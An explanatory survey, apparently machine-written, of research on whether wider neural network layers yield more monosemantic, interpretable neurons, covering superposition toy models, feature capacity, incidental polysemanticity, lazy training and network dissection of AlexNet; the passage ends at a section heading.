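The smallest case has two features and one dimension. If W is (1, −1), the features share the dimension, as French and dog shared a neuron in the earlier example, and h = x₁ − x₂. When only the first feature is present, at 0.8, h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, both correct. When the second is also present, at 0.5, h drops to 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is off by 0.5. If W is instead (1, 0), the first output is always correct, but the second is 0 whatever the feature's value.

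Which is better depends on how often the features are present. Suppose they are equally important, each is present with probability p, and there are no biases. Ignoring the second feature gives an average loss of p/3, because the mean square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Sharing gives a loss only when both features are present, so its average over all examples is p²/3. If each feature is present in one example out of a hundred, the loss from sharing is a hundred times lower.

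The ReLU on the output makes this possible by removing the −0.8 that would otherwise appear as a false reading of the second feature. Shi and colleagues note that as the two features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers almost all of their variance, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained. The benefit of the ReLU depends on the loss. The LessWrong post *alternative models of superposition* describes a model that fits dozens of features into two dimensions with no nonlinearity. Its loss counts errors only on features that are present, so false readings of absent features are not penalized.

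A shortage of dimensions does not always lead to sharing. Elhage and colleagues gave a small model two dimensions in which to store five features of different importance. When the features were always present, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. So premise 2 holds for rare features, but a network may leave out some common ones instead. Elhage and colleagues think this could explain why InceptionV1 has a higher fraction of polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and therefore rarer.

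### Why an activation function makes individual neurons special

The numbers in h, like those in the residual stream, are not neurons. Rotating all the feature directions with a matrix O leaves the outputs unchanged, since (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, so training does not favor aligning features with individual entries of h.

Applying a ReLU to h changes this. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each has its own neuron. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are still perpendicular. But the ReLU turns the second into (0, 0.71), which overlaps with the first. This overlap causes interference that the original layer doesn't have, so aligning features with neurons lowers the loss.

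Elhage and colleagues tested how far this alignment goes by training networks to calculate the absolute value of each feature. The natural method is |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per feature. Their networks had 40 neurons for 100 features, so they could handle only 20 features this way. Every neuron was monosemantic when the features were present all the time or 30 percent of the time. At 10 percent, a few neurons were slightly mixed. At 1 percent, some neurons were monosemantic and others were highly polysemantic, and at 0.1 percent all 40 were highly polysemantic. The number of neurons and the number of features were the same throughout, so width alone does not determine how much neurons mix features.

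### Feature capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. If W_i is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature that overlaps with no other and 0 for one that the layer ignores.

If two features share one dimension with W = (1, −1), each has capacity 1² / (1² + (−1)²) = ½. With two dimensions, the features can have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which don't overlap, so each has capacity 1² / (1² + 0²) = 1. The table lists some other arrangements.

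| Features and dimensions | Directions | Capacities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in one | 1 and −1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| Two in one, unequal lengths | 2 and 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1 |
| Two in two | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Two in two, rotated | (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Three in two | Length 1, 120 degrees apart | ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ | 2 |

Scherlis and colleagues proved that the features' total capacity can never exceed the number of dimensions. Some features must therefore share dimensions or go unrepresented when there are more features than dimensions. Every feature can have a capacity of 1 if there are at least as many dimensions as features. This is the mathematical basis for premise 3. But the rotated arrangement also has full capacity, so high capacity doesn't guarantee readable neurons.

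One dimension per feature is enough to store features, but computing with them can take more. The absolute value calculation takes two neurons per feature. Shi and colleagues describe a more general result for certain families of sparse logical tasks, where a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. So a network may need well over one neuron per feature before sharing becomes unnecessary.

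### Adding neurons while the number of features stays fixed

Jermyn and colleagues tested premise 3 by varying the number of neurons in networks that had to recover 512 features. Each feature was present in one out of 64 examples, so an example had about eight features. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 features into 64 numbers, which went into a single layer of ReLU neurons. Jermyn and colleagues then activated the features one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of the neuron's total activation across all features.

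In Jermyn and colleagues' experiments, the number of monosemantic neurons rose with width. The loss fell until there were about as many neurons as features, then barely improved. At each width, they compared an ordinary network with one they had steered toward monosemantic neurons. The steered network had a slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 neurons and a lower loss with more than 512. Because of this reversal, they tentatively suggest that networks mix features to cope with a shortage of neurons.

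The extra neurons take a lot of compute. Each has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so going from 512 to 1,024 neurons raises the number of weights from about 295,000 to 590,000. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the compute by leaving out connections at random, but leaving out even a modest share raised the loss so much that dense networks did better for the same compute.

Having enough neurons also did not guarantee that they would be monosemantic. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate, which sets how large each training step is. In the run with the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. Training had apparently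 settled into different minima with the same loss.

Jermyn and colleagues found that they could steer training toward the readable minima by starting the biases near −1. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive until its input is fairly strong, so weak interference from other features doesn't activate it. On the absolute value task, they also had to use a high learning rate or let the biases drift back toward zero more slowly.

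Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of neurons that each responded to many features. The group had 65 neurons when the input had 64 numbers, 33 when it had 32, and about 130 when it had 128. Together these neurons add a small correction to every output in proportion to the strength of the feature. Their number grows with the length of the input, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain them.

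The length of the input also mattered in another way. Jermyn and colleagues made the features more common while keeping 1,024 neurons. By the time about 128 features were present at once, twice the length of the input, almost no neurons were monosemantic, even though there were two neurons for every feature. The features had become too entangled before they reached the layer. Raising a transformer's width multiplier would not remove this entanglement, because it is already in the incoming vector.

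### Adding neurons without adding weights

Widening a layer normally adds weights as well as neurons, and either could be responsible for an improvement. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, separated the two by splitting neurons while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed:

1. Train a dense network until it has almost stopped improving.
2. Replace each neuron with α copies and divide its inputs among them, so that each input weight survives in exactly one copy. The other weights stay at zero.
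3. Give every copy the original bias and output weights. This adds some output weights, so remove the smallest weights in the network until the total is what it was before.
4. Continue training, and train the unsplit network for the same time as a comparison.

The main test uses a logical formula with eight clauses of four variables each. The formula is true if all four variables in at least one clause are true, and each clause counts as a feature. In the data, true variables have values from 3 to 3.5 and false ones from 0 to 0.5. A neuron with weights of 1 on the four variables of a clause and a bias of −11 is therefore active only when all four are true. If it has the same weights on the variables of a second clause, two true variables from each clause are enough to activate it, which is a false alarm because neither clause is true.

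With eight neurons, the dense network reached 78.7 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Kong and colleagues then split each neuron in two. Accuracy rose to 88.7 percent when they divided the inputs at random, and to 99.4 percent when they kept the variables of each clause together.

They explain the gain by counting collisions, meaning cases where one neuron has connections to every variable of two different clauses. In the dense network, every pair of clauses collides in every neuron. After a random split, a neuron keeps any given input with probability 1/α, so it keeps all 2k variables of two clauses with probability of about α^−2k, where k is the number of variables per clause. There are also α times as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions changes by a factor of

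α × α^−2k = α^−(2k−1)

For α = 2 and k = 4, this is 2^−7, or 1/128. With eight neurons and 28 pairs of clauses, the dense network has 224 collisions, and the formula predicts 1.75 after the split.

Random splitting also separates variables that belong to the same clause. Each neuron has about a 1/16 chance of keeping all four variables of a particular clause, so the chance that none of the 16 neurons does is (15/16)¹⁶, or 36 percent. By Kong and colleagues' formula, the network would need about 41 neurons before splitting to cover all eight clauses with 95 percent probability, but it had eight. That may be why the random split did so much worse than the split by clause.

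Kong and colleagues also measured feature capacity in networks trained for less time. The total, which can be at most 8 with eight clauses, averaged 3.9 in dense networks with eight neurons, 6.8 after random splitting and 7.0 after splitting by clause. The weight vectors of different neurons also became less similar, though some of this decrease is automatic because two copies with no inputs in common have a similarity of zero.

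### Where splitting stops helping

The gains shrink as the original network gets wider. Kong and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 categories, using vectors from CLIP as inputs. They also ran a control in which they chose each copy's inputs independently, so the inputs could overlap. The table gives each version's accuracy in percent.

| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Split, inputs may overlap | Split, disjoint inputs |
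|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 72.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| 64 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.4 |

Splitting neurons with overlapping inputs did worse than splitting them with disjoint inputs at every width except four neurons, where the two practically tied. From 32 neurons up, the overlapping split did worse than no split. Kong and colleagues conclude that the gains come from reducing collisions, not from widening alone. The results for narrow networks fit this conclusion less well, since the overlapping split achieved all of the disjoint split's gain with four neurons, seven of its eight points with eight neurons, and about two-thirds of its gain with 16.

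The control also has a handicap unrelated to collisions, because when two copies each receive a random half of the inputs, a quarter of the inputs reach neither copy and the network loses that information. The collision formula assumes that each neuron's inputs are chosen independently of the others', so it describes the control better than the disjoint split and can't explain why disjoint inputs do better. The control resembles the random wiring that raised the loss for Jermyn and colleagues, which suggests that spreading weights over more neurons helps only if it is done carefully or the network has very few neurons to begin with.

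Some of the largest gains may have little to do with features sharing neurons. When Kong and colleagues trained an image network and its classifier together, the dense version with four neurons scored 1 percent, which is chance level for 100 categories, while the split versions reached about 30 percent. The dense network had learned nothing, so its score doesn't measure how much interference harms a working network.

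The shrinking gains fit premise 3, because a network with enough neurons has less to gain from more. With all 100 categories, random splitting added 5.9 points at 10 neurons and 0.9 at 25. With only 40 categories, it added 0.8 points at 10 neurons and 0.2 at 25. But when Kong and colleagues increased neurons and categories together, from 10 neurons and 40 categories to 25 neurons and 100 categories, the gain rose from 0.8 points to a peak of 2.3, then fell to 0.9. A wider network can therefore be as short of neurons as a narrow one if it has more to represent.

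### Whether the supply of features runs out

Jermyn and colleagues' networks had only 512 features to learn, so premise 5 was true by design at widths above 512. Elhage and colleagues studied the opposite case, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As long as the features far outnumbered the dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the model learned. In this case, premise 5 fails and widening the layer doesn't reduce sharing.

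Real features differ in importance, and how quickly importance falls off makes a large difference. Scherlis and colleagues worked out the best way to divide capacity in a small network that squares its activations. Let v_i be the importance of feature i, and let κ be the kurtosis of the features, which is high when they are usually zero. There is a threshold λ, which falls as the layer gets wider, such that a feature

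- gets a dimension of its own if v_i > λ
- shares if v_i is between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ
- goes unrepresented if v_i is lower than that.

For example, if each feature is present in one input out of 21 and equals plus or minus a fixed value when present, its kurtosis is 21. Features then share if their importance is between a tenth of λ and λ. The table shows approximate results from applying Scherlis and colleagues' capacity formula to two possible importance curves, where i is a feature's rank and there are infinitely many features.

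| Dimensions | v_i = 1/i: own dimension | v_i = 1/i: sharing | v_i = 0.8^i: own dimension | v_i = 0.8^i: sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 350 | 97 | 10 |
| 200 | 80 | 700 | 197 | 10 |
| 400 | 160 | 1,400 | 397 | 10 |

If importance falls as 1/i, where i is a feature's rank, about 90 percent of the represented features share dimensions at every width. Widening the layer gives some features their own dimension but also adds new features that share. If importance instead falls by a fifth with each rank, about ten features share however wide the layer is, so the fraction that shares drops from 9 percent to 2.5 percent as the layer widens. Premise 5 therefore holds for the second curve but not the first.

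Nobody knows which curve better describes a real network. Elhage and colleagues list estimating the curve as an open problem, along with whether superposition would disappear with enough scale. In language, the frequency of the i-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/i. That is some reason to expect many rare but useful features in language, though a feature's frequency isn't the same as its importance.

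The loss of language models also provides indirect evidence. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports experiments on toy models with 10,240 features and a varying number of dimensions m. When features overlap heavily, the predicted loss is proportional to 1/m, because two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Doubling m therefore halves the interference but doesn't eliminate it. For language models, the paper reports a fitted loss with a term proportional to 1/m^0.98, which is very close to the prediction. This is consistent with features still sharing dimensions in the largest models in the fit, although other mechanisms might produce a similar curve. But m is the length of the model's vector, not the number of neurons in an MLP layer, so the result doesn't show whether raising the width multiplier alone would give features enough room.

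## Why neurons can stay mixed when there is room to spare

Premise 4 is that training gives each feature its own neuron once a layer has enough of them. Spare neurons make this possible but don't guarantee it. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the loss, so if a network can reach a low loss with mixed neurons, the neurons may stay mixed. This happened in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks at low learning rates, even with two neurons per feature.

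### Two features on one neuron by chance

*Incidental polysemanticity* describes how features can share a neuron by accident. Before training, random weights make every neuron respond slightly to every feature, and training strengthens some of these responses. If something also pushes each feature to use few neurons, the neuron that started with the strongest response to a feature usually becomes the only one that represents it. If one neuron starts with the strongest response to both dogs and airplanes, it can end up representing both, no matter how many unused neurons the layer has.

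The paper demonstrates this in a variant of the toy model of superposition that has at least as many neurons as features and no biases:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx)

In training, the model receives one feature at a time, at strength 1. Let W_i be the list of weights that connect feature i to the m neurons, and W_ik its weight on neuron k. The loss is

L = Σ_i [ (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j)² + λ Σ_k |W_ik| ]

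The first term measures how badly the model reconstructs the feature that is present, and the second measures false readings of the others. The third is an L1 penalty, which increases the loss in proportion to the size of each weight.

The first term pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes every weight down by the same amount. So a weight grows only if its size is above a threshold:

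θ = λ / (1 − |W_i|²)

Suppose λ is 0.1 and a feature has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 on three neurons. The threshold is 0.19, so the first two weights grow and the third shrinks. This raises |W_i|², which raises the threshold. By the time the first two weights have reached 0.8 and 0.35, the threshold is above 0.4 and the second weight starts to shrink too. Eventually only one neuron still represents the feature.

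Whether two features on the same neuron both stay there depends on the signs of their weights. If the signs are equal, each feature causes a false reading of the other, and the second term of the loss pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU on the output removes the false reading, as it did when two features shared one dimension in the earlier toy model. Sharing then adds nothing to the loss, so training doesn't separate the features, even though plenty of other neurons are available.

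### How many collisions to expect

With n features and m neurons, the probability that two given features have the same strongest neuron at the start is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2m

About half of these pairs have opposite signs and can keep sharing a neuron, so the paper predicts about n²/4m polysemantic neurons after training. The table shows the results of both formulas for 100 features.

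| Neurons | Colliding pairs | Predicted polysemantic neurons | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5 | 25 | 25% |
| 200 | 24.8 | 12.5 | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0025% |

The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. The observed counts fell with width as predicted, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate.

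There are more pairs of features sharing a neuron than there are shared neurons, since three features on one neuron make three pairs. With 100 features and 100 neurons, random assignment initially puts two or more features on about 26 neurons and leaves about 37 with none.

Removing accidental sharing through width alone takes far more neurons than features. The predicted number of polysemantic neurons drops below one only when m exceeds n²/4, which is 25 million neurons for 10,000 features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result for sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features. If the autoencoder has at least n² neurons, each feature very probably starts with a separate neuron that focuses on it.

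But the share of polysemantic neurons falls much faster than this suggests. If the number of features stays fixed, doubling the width halves the number of polysemantic neurons and cuts their share of the layer to a quarter. So we should expect accidental sharing to leave a few mixed neurons in a wide layer, but that is no reason to expect widening to fail. However, if premise 5 is false and the number of features doubles along with the number of neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons also doubles and their share stays the same.

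### What happens when features occur together

A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on showing the model only one feature at a time. When two features that share a neuron with opposite signs are both present, they cancel, as French and dog did in the two-neuron layer. Because this causes errors, the commenter expected sharing to disappear if features occurred together often enough and training lasted long enough. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect of co-occurrence needs measuring.

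The networks of Jermyn and colleagues, which had 512 features and 1,024 neurons, offer an indirect comparison. The formula would predict accidental sharing in 64 of those neurons. But several features were present at once, and in the best run almost every feature had a monosemantic neuron. This fits the commenter's prediction, but it isn't a clean test, because the neurons used ReLUs and couldn't store two features as positive and negative activations.

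In this model, the L1 penalty gives most features a single neuron, but it also keeps a few pairs of features on the same neuron. Without it, training would not favour aligning features with neurons, and practically every neuron would respond to every feature. Jermyn and colleagues applied an L1 penalty to activations and found that a weak penalty left more polysemantic solutions and a strong one hurt performance on the task. A network that started with negative biases and no penalty had about as many monosemantic neurons as the best penalized network, and a lower loss.

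L1 penalties are uncommon in large networks, so accidental sharing matters there only if something else pushes features onto few neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a workshop paper on the same work, gives noise in the neurons as a second cause. This is plausible because *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014) found that adding noise to a network trained on handwritten digits made its activations sparser and less correlated.

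Nobody knows what fraction of the mixing in real networks is accidental, or whether accidental mixing can be identified from the trained network alone. If a researcher did find a neuron that was mixed by accident, *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests a smaller change than widening the whole layer. The researcher would duplicate the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train a bit longer, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. The method resembles the neuron splitting of Kong and colleagues. The paper reports no test of it.

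### One feature spread over many neurons

A wide layer can also spread each feature across so many neurons that each one carries little information. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, found signs of this in small convolutional image classifiers. They first compared two networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The networks differed only in the width of the last hidden layer, which had 20 neurons in one and 2,048 in the other. Both reached 99.0 percent accuracy.

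To see what the whole layer responded to, they made activation atlases:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the layer's activations.
2. Arrange these on a two-dimensional map with similar activations close together, and average them within each cell of a 15 × 15 grid.
3. For each average, generate an image that produces a similar pattern of activations.

They used the same procedure to generate images for single neurons, with a target pattern in which only one randomly chosen neuron was active. These images looked like digits and seemed about as interpretable as the atlas in the narrow network, but not in the wide one. However, the wide network's atlas showed distinctions missing from the narrow network's, such as between 7s with and without a line through them.

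Gilboa and Gur-Ari repeated the comparison on digits shifted sideways by varying amounts and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. For CIFAR-10, they widened every layer.

| Dataset | Widths | Accuracy | Seen only in the wide network's atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 and 2,048 | 99.0% and 99.0% | Closed 4s, looped 2s, crossed 7s |
| Shifted MNIST | 20 and 2,048 | 96.0% and 96.8% | How far the digit had moved |
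| CIFAR-10 | 64 and 2,048 | 83% and 82% | Colour of cars, direction horses face |

In all three cases, single neurons looked less interpretable in the wide network. The layer's activations were also not sparse, and Gilboa and Gur-Ari concluded that information was spread across the whole layer.

They confirmed experimentally that wide layers as a whole contain more information. They trained networks to detect how far a digit had moved, then retrained only the last layer to recognize the digit. The widths ranged from 250 to 2,000, and the narrower networks had more layers to keep the number of parameters about the same. Accuracy on the original task barely depended on width, but accuracy on the new task rose sharply with it. Much of the rise came before the width reached 784, the number of pixels in the image, so narrower layers may have done worse partly because they lacked the room to pass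 on the whole image. Wide layers also did better in a similar experiment on photographs, where the networks learned three broad categories and then had to distinguish narrower ones.

The evidence about single neurons is weaker. Gilboa and Gur-Ari judged the generated images by eye, without independent raters or an interpretability score. They also looked at a random sample of neurons, which could easily miss a small readable group. If the wide layer had 20 readable neurons, as many as the narrow layer had in total, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 91 percent of the time. The samples therefore support the claim that a smaller share of neurons is readable in the wide layer, but they don't show that the wide layer has fewer readable neurons.

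The image generator may also have put the wide network at a disadvantage. It favours images whose whole activation pattern resembles the target, and an image that activates only one neuron is probably harder to find with 2,048 densely active neurons than with 20. Showing people real images that strongly activate each neuron would have avoided this problem.

### When hidden neurons barely change

In a very wide layer, each neuron may need to change so little that training hardly affects what it responds to. Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, where neuron j has incoming weights b_j and outgoing weight a_j, and α(m) is a fixed scale that depends on the width:

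f(x) = α(m) Σ_j a_j ReLU(b_j · x)

Suppose the output has to change by 1, and every neuron's term changes by the same amount, δ. Then m × α(m) × δ = 1. If α(m) is 1/√m, then δ is also 1/√m, which is 0.1 for 100 neurons and 0.01 for 10,000. If α(m) is 1/m, then δ is 1 at every width.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use the term "lazy training" for cases where the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights w₀:

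f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + Df(w₀)(w − w₀)

Here Df(w₀) describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A lazy network can fit its training data while its hidden neurons respond to almost the same inputs as before training. Those responses came from random weights, so we have little reason to expect the neurons to be interpretable.

Chizat and colleagues illustrated the difference by training 20 neurons to imitate a network of three. When the initial weights were small, the neurons moved to the three correct directions. When the initial weights were large, the neurons barely moved, although the network fitted its training data about equally well. Large enough initial weights can therefore cause lazy training even in a layer of only 20 neurons.

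Lazy training also hurts accuracy on real images. Chizat and colleagues widened two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and trained each both normally and with its output scaled up, which makes training lazy. On CIFAR-10, lazy training lowered VGG-11's accuracy from 89.7 to 61.7 percent and ResNet-18's from 91.0 to 56.7 percent. In the lazy versions, essentially every neuron was active on the same inputs as before training. They concluded that wide networks that perform well are far from lazy.

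Whether a wide network becomes lazy depends on its parameterization, the rules that set the scale of the weights and the learning rate at each width. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a large family of parameterizations. They proved that as width goes to infinity, each one that keeps training stable and lets the network learn at all leads either to lazy training or to hidden layers that learn features, but not both.

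Under the standard parameterization, the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/width to keep training stable, and the infinite-width limit is lazy. Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parameterization, or μP, which starts the output weights at a typical size of 1/width instead of 1/√width and rescales the first layer so that its weights can still change substantially at any width. With one hidden layer, this is equivalent to choosing α(m) = 1/m in the formula above. They tested both limits on Word2Vec, which learns vectors for words. In the lazy limit, the vectors for US cities and states remained essentially random, while with μP the two groups became easier to separate as width increased.

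These theorems concern infinite width and don't imply that large networks with the standard parameterization are lazy. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* that the learning rates that work best in practice shrink much more slowly with width than the theory predicts. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, training stayed stable at these higher rates and all hidden layers kept learning features. Training with squared error was not stable at these rates. Lazy training is therefore unlikely to be a common cause of unreadable neurons in the models people use, but it can distort an experiment on width.

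The CIFAR-10 comparison by Gilboa and Gur-Ari may be an example. They set the learning rate to 1/width, the same scaling that leads to lazy training in Yang and Hu's limit. The wide network's learning rate was therefore 32 times lower than the narrow one's, and either the width or the learning rate could have made its neurons harder to interpret. The MNIST result doesn't have this problem because the learning rate was 0.01 at both widths.

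Gilboa and Gur-Ari's wide networks were probably not completely lazy, since the trained networks produced interpretable atlases and an untrained one did not. Gilboa and Gur-Ari suggest how a nearly lazy layer could still contain readable features. A classifier with ten categories uses only ten directions in the layer's 2,048-dimensional space of activations, so activations could change a lot along those directions while each neuron changes very little. This would explain why groups of neurons were interpretable and single neurons were not, but Gilboa and Gur-Ari did not test it.

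### Neurons that specialize

Abedsoltan and colleagues found that ordinary MLPs can develop dedicated neurons even when they have many more neurons than the task seems to need. In their 25-cluster experiment, each input was a list of 60 numbers. The first 25 encoded the input's cluster, the next 25 contained one predictive number for each cluster, and the last ten were irrelevant. For an input from the third cluster, for example, the answer depended only on the third predictive number, apart from a little noise.

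A neuron counted as specialized if its weights lay almost entirely on the two numbers that mattered for one cluster (a cosine of at least 0.9). It counted as monosemantic if more than half of its activation energy also came from that cluster. A neuron that responded equally to every cluster would get 4 percent from each. A harder version of the experiment had 50 clusters, whose directions overlapped because the inputs had only 40 numbers. The important neurons are those that together made up 99.9 percent of total importance. The table shows the approximate percentage of them that passed both tests, with the number that passed in brackets.

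| Activation function | 25 clusters | 50 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10% (401) | 22% (736) |
| GELU | 36% (153) | 49% (245) |
| ReGLU (gated) | 42% (172) | 75% (298) |
| SwiGLU (gated) | 41% (103) | 27% (190) |

ReLU networks had the most monosemantic neurons, but these made up the lowest share of important neurons because the networks had more than 3,300 important neurons in total. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomized the directions of the weights, almost no neurons counted as specialized, so the specialization came from training.

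They also proved that, under certain assumptions, every neuron in a ReLU network specializes early in training, meaning that its weights align with a single cluster. The proof assumes unlimited data, infinitely small training steps, perpendicular cluster directions, the same cubic rule in every cluster and very small initial weights. A neuron whose weights cover several clusters is in an unstable position because concentrating the weights on one cluster gives a larger benefit. In a simplified case where the weights have a fixed length of 1 and the benefit is the sum of their cubes, weights of (1, 0) give a benefit of 1, while weights of (0.71, 0.71) give only about 0.71.

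This reverses the assignment that causes accidental sharing. In that model, each feature settles on a neuron, and two features can settle on the same one. In the theorem, each neuron settles on a cluster at random, so two neurons can duplicate each other but no neuron aligns with two clusters. The layer only has to be wide enough to cover every cluster. For K clusters, the probability of missing one is at most η if

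m ≥ K log(K/η)

With 25 clusters and η = 0.01, about 196 neurons are enough, far fewer than a quadratic rule would require. A layer of 4,096 neurons would average about 164 per cluster.

The difference in data may explain why the two models lead to opposite results. In both, each input belongs to one category. But in the clustered data, the predictive numbers for all 25 clusters vary in every input, including those for the 24 clusters that are irrelevant to the answer. A neuron with weights on the numbers for two clusters would pick up noise from one whenever the other mattered. Sharing is therefore harmful on almost every input, whereas it is harmless in the model of accidental sharing.

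The theorem covers only the alignment of weights, and a neuron can align with one cluster and still respond to others. For example, fewer than half of the specialized GELU neurons in the 25-cluster experiment were monosemantic. The experiments also used conditions that favour specialization: well-separated clusters, very small initial weights and a μP-style scaling that avoids lazy training. Every experiment used a width of 4,096, so the results don't show whether a wider layer would have a higher share of dedicated neurons or just more copies of the same ones.

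## Evidence from image models

Researchers first measured the effect of width on interpretability in 2017, in an image classifier. Most of the later evidence comes from comparing finished networks, which usually differ in depth, architecture or training data as well as in width.

### A wider AlexNet

Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet by tripling the number of channels in its last convolutional layer, conv5, from 256 to 768. They trained the network on Places365, a dataset of photographs in 365 scene categories such as kitchens and coasts. The wider network was half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet, but many more channels in conv5 counted as concept detectors, and they detected many more different concepts.

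Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tripled the width of the second, third and fourth layers in a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. This network was about half a point more accurate than the standard one and detected more concepts in all its convolutional layers. Differences between training runs probably don't explain these increases, since three standard AlexNets trained from different random weights had similar numbers of detectors.

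Width was not the only change, however. Both wide networks also lost their fully connected layers. Instead, they average each channel's activations over the image and calculate the score for a scene category directly from those averages:

score for category c = Σ_k w_ck × (average activation of channel k)

Suppose channel k responds to both sinks and trees. Every tree in a photograph then adds to the score for kitchens, and there are no later layers to tell the two apart. Training therefore favors separating sinks from trees more strongly than it does in the standard network. Neither paper reports results for a 256-channel conv5 with the new classifier, so the classifier may account for some of the extra detectors in that layer. It is less likely to explain those in earlier layers, which don't feed into it directly.

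Bau and colleagues also tried 1,024 and 2,048 channels in conv5, apparently with the same new classifier, and found no significant further increase in the number of different concepts. Of the comparisons in these studies, this one comes closest to changing width alone. If the number of concepts stays the same while the layer grows from 768 to 2,048 channels, concepts per channel fall by more than 60 percent.

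### Why the number of concepts stopped rising

Bau and colleagues suggested two explanations. AlexNet may be unable to separate images into more concepts, or classifying scenes may not require more of them. Their other results give some support to the second explanation, because they show that the task influences which concepts a network learns. AlexNets trained on Places365 had the most concept detectors, while those trained without labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One trained to colour greyscale images had almost no colour detectors. However, these results don't show that AlexNet, at 768 channels, had already learned all the concepts useful for classifying scenes.

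The scoring method may also have created a ceiling, because it can match channels only to the 1,197 concepts in Broden. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that Broden lacks. A channel can also be too specific to match a Broden label. Suppose a channel detects poodles perfectly, but Broden has no poodle label and poodles make up 3 percent of its dog pixels. The channel's IoU with "dog" is then at most 0.03, below the cut-off of 0.04, so it doesn't count as a dog detector. If extra channels mostly make finer distinctions, this method will miss them.

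Some of the 1,197 concepts also cover too few pixels for any channel to reach an IoU of 0.04. The method marks about 0.5 percent of positions for every channel, so even a perfect detector falls short if its concept covers less than 0.02 percent of the pixels (0.02/0.5 = 0.04).

Counting distinct concepts also hides duplicates. Suppose that, at every width, half of a layer's channels are readable and each of these detects one of 150 concepts, chosen at random.

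| Channels | Readable channels | Expected number of different concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 86 |
| 768 | 384 | 139 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 145 |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 150 |

This made-up layer shows the same pattern as conv5, with a large gain up to 768 channels and a very small one after that, even though half of its channels are readable at every width. We therefore can't tell from the levelling off in AlexNet whether the additional channels were unreadable, repeated known concepts, or detected things that Broden has no label for.

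Asking people to interpret the channels would help to separate these possibilities. In a standard AlexNet trained on Places205, a related dataset, raters could interpret 194 of the 256 channels in conv5, or 76 percent. The share of interpretable channels therefore had little room to rise, regardless of how the number of concepts changed.

The choice between counts and shares also affects Zhou and colleagues' comparison of architectures. ResNet-152 detected the largest number of distinct concepts in its last convolutional layer, but VGG-16, whose last layer has a quarter as many channels, detected the most per channel. Zhou and colleagues preferred the count because it measures how many concepts a network covers, but acknowledged that it may favour large networks.

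### A widened ResNet among nine models

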